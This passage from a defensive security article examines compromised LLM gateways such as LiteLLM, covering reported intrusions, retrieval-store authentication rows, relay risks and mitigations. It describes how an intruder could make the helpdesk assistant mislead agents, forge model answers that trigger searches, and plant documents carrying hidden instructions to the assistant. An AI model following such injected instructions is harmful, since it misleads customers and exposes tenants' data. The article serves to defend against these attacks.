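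At the helpdesk company, the intruder could make the assistant tell Alder's agents that faulty kettles can't be returned after seven days, and the agents would repeat this to customers. If the assistant can create tickets or issue refunds, the intruder could make it do that too.

When the gateway is compromised, only checks outside it can still work. The helpdesk application can keep its own list of permitted tools and ask the agent to confirm anything that costs money, as long as the application records the confirmation itself. Any safety check that relies on a model should reach that model without going through the gateway.

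### What attackers have done so far

Wiz's decoy servers recorded 90 days of attacks. In one, the attacker used the MCP test feature to start a cryptocurrency miner. The miner kept running after its files disappeared from the disk, and the connection test reported success. No file on the server contained the master key, so other attackers read it from the running program's memory, which requires knowing how LiteLLM works internally.

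Decoys hold no documents, so they can't show what an attacker would do with Alder's manuals. On August 26, Microsoft described three intrusions into AI systems in use:

| System | What it does | What the intruders did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LiteLLM | Gateway | Copied credentials from the environment and the database, installed a miner, and left themselves a way back in |
| RAGFlow | Document processing and retrieval | Changed the application so that it sent them every provider key entered from then on |
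| Kestra | Runs automated workflows | Read the settings of other programs on the same machine, and installed a miner |

In the LiteLLM case, the intruders found the PostgreSQL login in the gateway's environment variables and used it to copy the tables of model settings and virtual keys. Microsoft has high confidence that they got in through the exposed gateway, and considers the attack consistent with the command injection and Starlette flaws.

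RAGFlow is the closest of the three to the helpdesk's retrieval system. The intruders first made the server contact an outside address they had chosen, probably as a test, and ran their own code several days later. An alert on that first connection could have given the operator time to react. Microsoft does not know which flaw let them run code. It describes the theft of keys and does not mention documents, but the intruders could probably have read some, because their code ran inside the application that processes documents.

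The hidden code loaded whenever RAGFlow started. If the operator had responded in the usual way and replaced the stolen keys in the same installation, the intruders would have received the new ones too. The operator has to rebuild the server from a clean copy before replacing the keys.

Three cases from a company that sells detection software don't show how often this happens. The intruders seem to have wanted credentials and computing power, which they can sell or use anywhere, whereas a competitor of Alder's would want the documents.

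### What the retrieval store still protects

If an intruder controls the helpdesk company's gateway from 9:00 to 11:00 on a working day, how much of the retrieval store they can search depends on how the store identifies callers.

| What the store accepts | What the intruder can search |
| --- | --- |
| A general login that the gateway holds | Everything |
| A plain header, or a token that the gateway signs | Any tenant's documents, as any user |
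| Only tokens from the login service, with users' tokens passing through the gateway | What the users active that morning may read |
| Only tokens from the login service, with users' tokens bypassing the gateway | Nothing directly |

In the second row, the store enforces its ownership rule correctly, but this protects no one because the intruder can claim to be Alder or Birch. If the intruder copied the signing key, they can keep doing so after 11:00, until the store stops accepting that key.

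In the third row, the intruder needs a captured token for each person they impersonate. If Birch is closed for a holiday, no Birch tokens arrive and the intruder can't search Birch's documents. Every Alder agent may read all of Alder's manuals, so the intruder needs only one agent's token to read them, but can't read the recall notes unless a manager logs in.

Five-minute tokens barely limit the intruder during those two hours, because the agents' software keeps sending new ones. They help afterward, because the last captured token expires by 11:05, though any token the intruder exchanged it for has its own expiry time. Customers who use virtual keys don't get this protection. The gateway has to vouch for them, so they belong in the second row.

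The fourth row applies when the gateway sits only between the application and the model provider. The intruder then never sees a user's token, but retrieved chunks still pass through the gateway in prompts. Suppose Alder has 10,000 chunks and its agents ask 2,000 questions a day, each of which retrieves five. If every chunk were equally likely to come up, the share that an intruder would see in one day is

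1 − (1 − 5/10,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real questions repeatedly retrieve the same few documents, so the true share would be much lower. It would still include the documents Alder uses most.

If the model can run its own searches, the intruder can also speed this up by forging an answer that asks for one. The application runs the search, and the results come back through the gateway in the next prompt. If the application searches with the user's identity, the store returns only what that user may read, so a forged search in a Birch session can't return Alder's recall notes. With the unrestricted login from the first section, one forged search could reach everything in the store. Nobody appears to have tested this combination, so the conclusion rests on how the design works.

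Sharing a database would undo the protection. LiteLLM keeps its keys in PostgreSQL, and a company that uses pgvector keeps its document chunks in PostgreSQL too. If one login covered both, the intruders in Microsoft's LiteLLM case could have copied the documents along with the keys. Row-level security would not have stopped them, because they were running their own SQL. The document store needs its own login, which the gateway never holds, and ideally its own server.

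Documents that an intruder uploads with a captured token stay in the store after the break-in, and may carry hidden instructions to Alder's assistant months later. The company can find them if the store itself records who uploaded each chunk and when.

### Which defenses would have helped

A gateway has a control plane, which changes settings, keys and policy, and a data plane, which carries requests. LiteLLM serves both from the same address, so a customer who can send a request can also try the administrator functions. An operator can put the control plane on a private network that customers can't reach.

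Here is how that measure and two others would probably have fared against this year's flaws, judging from how each flaw worked:

| Flaw | Private control plane | Permission check in every function | Outgoing connections only to approved addresses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned packages | No | No | Yes, by blocking the delivery of stolen data |
| SQL injection in the key check | No | No | No |
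| Command injection in the test feature | Yes | Probably | Partly, by blocking downloads |
| Obsidian Security's three flaws | Yes | Yes | No |
| Failed key check on the MCP endpoint | No | Yes | No |
| Changed configuration | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Redirected requests | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

A private control plane costs little and would have blocked about half of these. Its main drawback is that customers need another way to create their own keys, such as a page on the helpdesk company's site that does only that and identifies the tenant from the verified login.

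SQL injection gets past all three measures because the database's reply returns to the attacker as an ordinary response. The fix is to pass the caller's text to the database separately from the query. Until an operator installs it, letting only the company's own applications connect to the gateway reduces the risk. Sysdig recommends keeping LiteLLM off the public internet in any case.

Approved addresses have to be exact, because a rule that allowed any domain with "litellm" in its name would have let the March malware send out the data it stole.

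Short-lived provider credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen copy, though they don't prevent the break-in. If the March malware had copied a credential with an hour left, the thief would have had an hour to use it, whereas an ordinary provider key works until somebody revokes it. An intruder who is still on the server can usually request fresh credentials just as the gateway does, so the operator also needs a spending limit at the provider.

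Microsoft recommends moving provider keys out of environment variables and into a managed secret store. That would have prevented the simplest theft in its LiteLLM case, but attackers could still read a key from memory, as Wiz observed, because the gateway has to load the key to use it.

If the gateway logs every prompt and keeps the logs for 30 days, an intruder who controls it for two hours can read the past month's prompts as well as the live traffic. The helpdesk company needs token counts for billing and some record of who called which model, but neither requires storing the prompt text. If it must keep prompts to investigate complaints, it can send them to a separate system that the gateway can write to but not read.

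### Gateways that somebody else runs

Some companies send requests through a relay, a gateway that an outside business operates. The relay's operator already has the access that Obsidian Security's researchers had to break in to get. It can read and store the prompts, alter the answers, or substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer paid for, and the customer has no direct way to check. An established company is unlikely to do this because it has a contract to honor and a reputation to protect, but neither prevents a break-in.

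Obsidian Security advises against unknown relays, especially cheap resellers. Some prices are very low because the seller is offering access to other people's AI systems, as marketplaces such as silver.inc do. If the helpdesk company bought from such a marketplace, thieves would be handling Alder's returns policy and its customers' names.

If a relay's customers use their own provider keys, this prevents the cache leaks between customers described in the previous section, but the relay then holds those keys. A company that gives a relay its own provider key should create a separate one for the relay, with a low spending limit, so that it can revoke that key without interrupting anything else.

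A customer can also test a relay by putting a decoy credential in a prompt. The credential grants no access but raises an alert when anyone tries it. An alert is strong evidence that someone read the prompt and used the credential, but the absence of one proves very little, because a careful operator could record everything and never try it.
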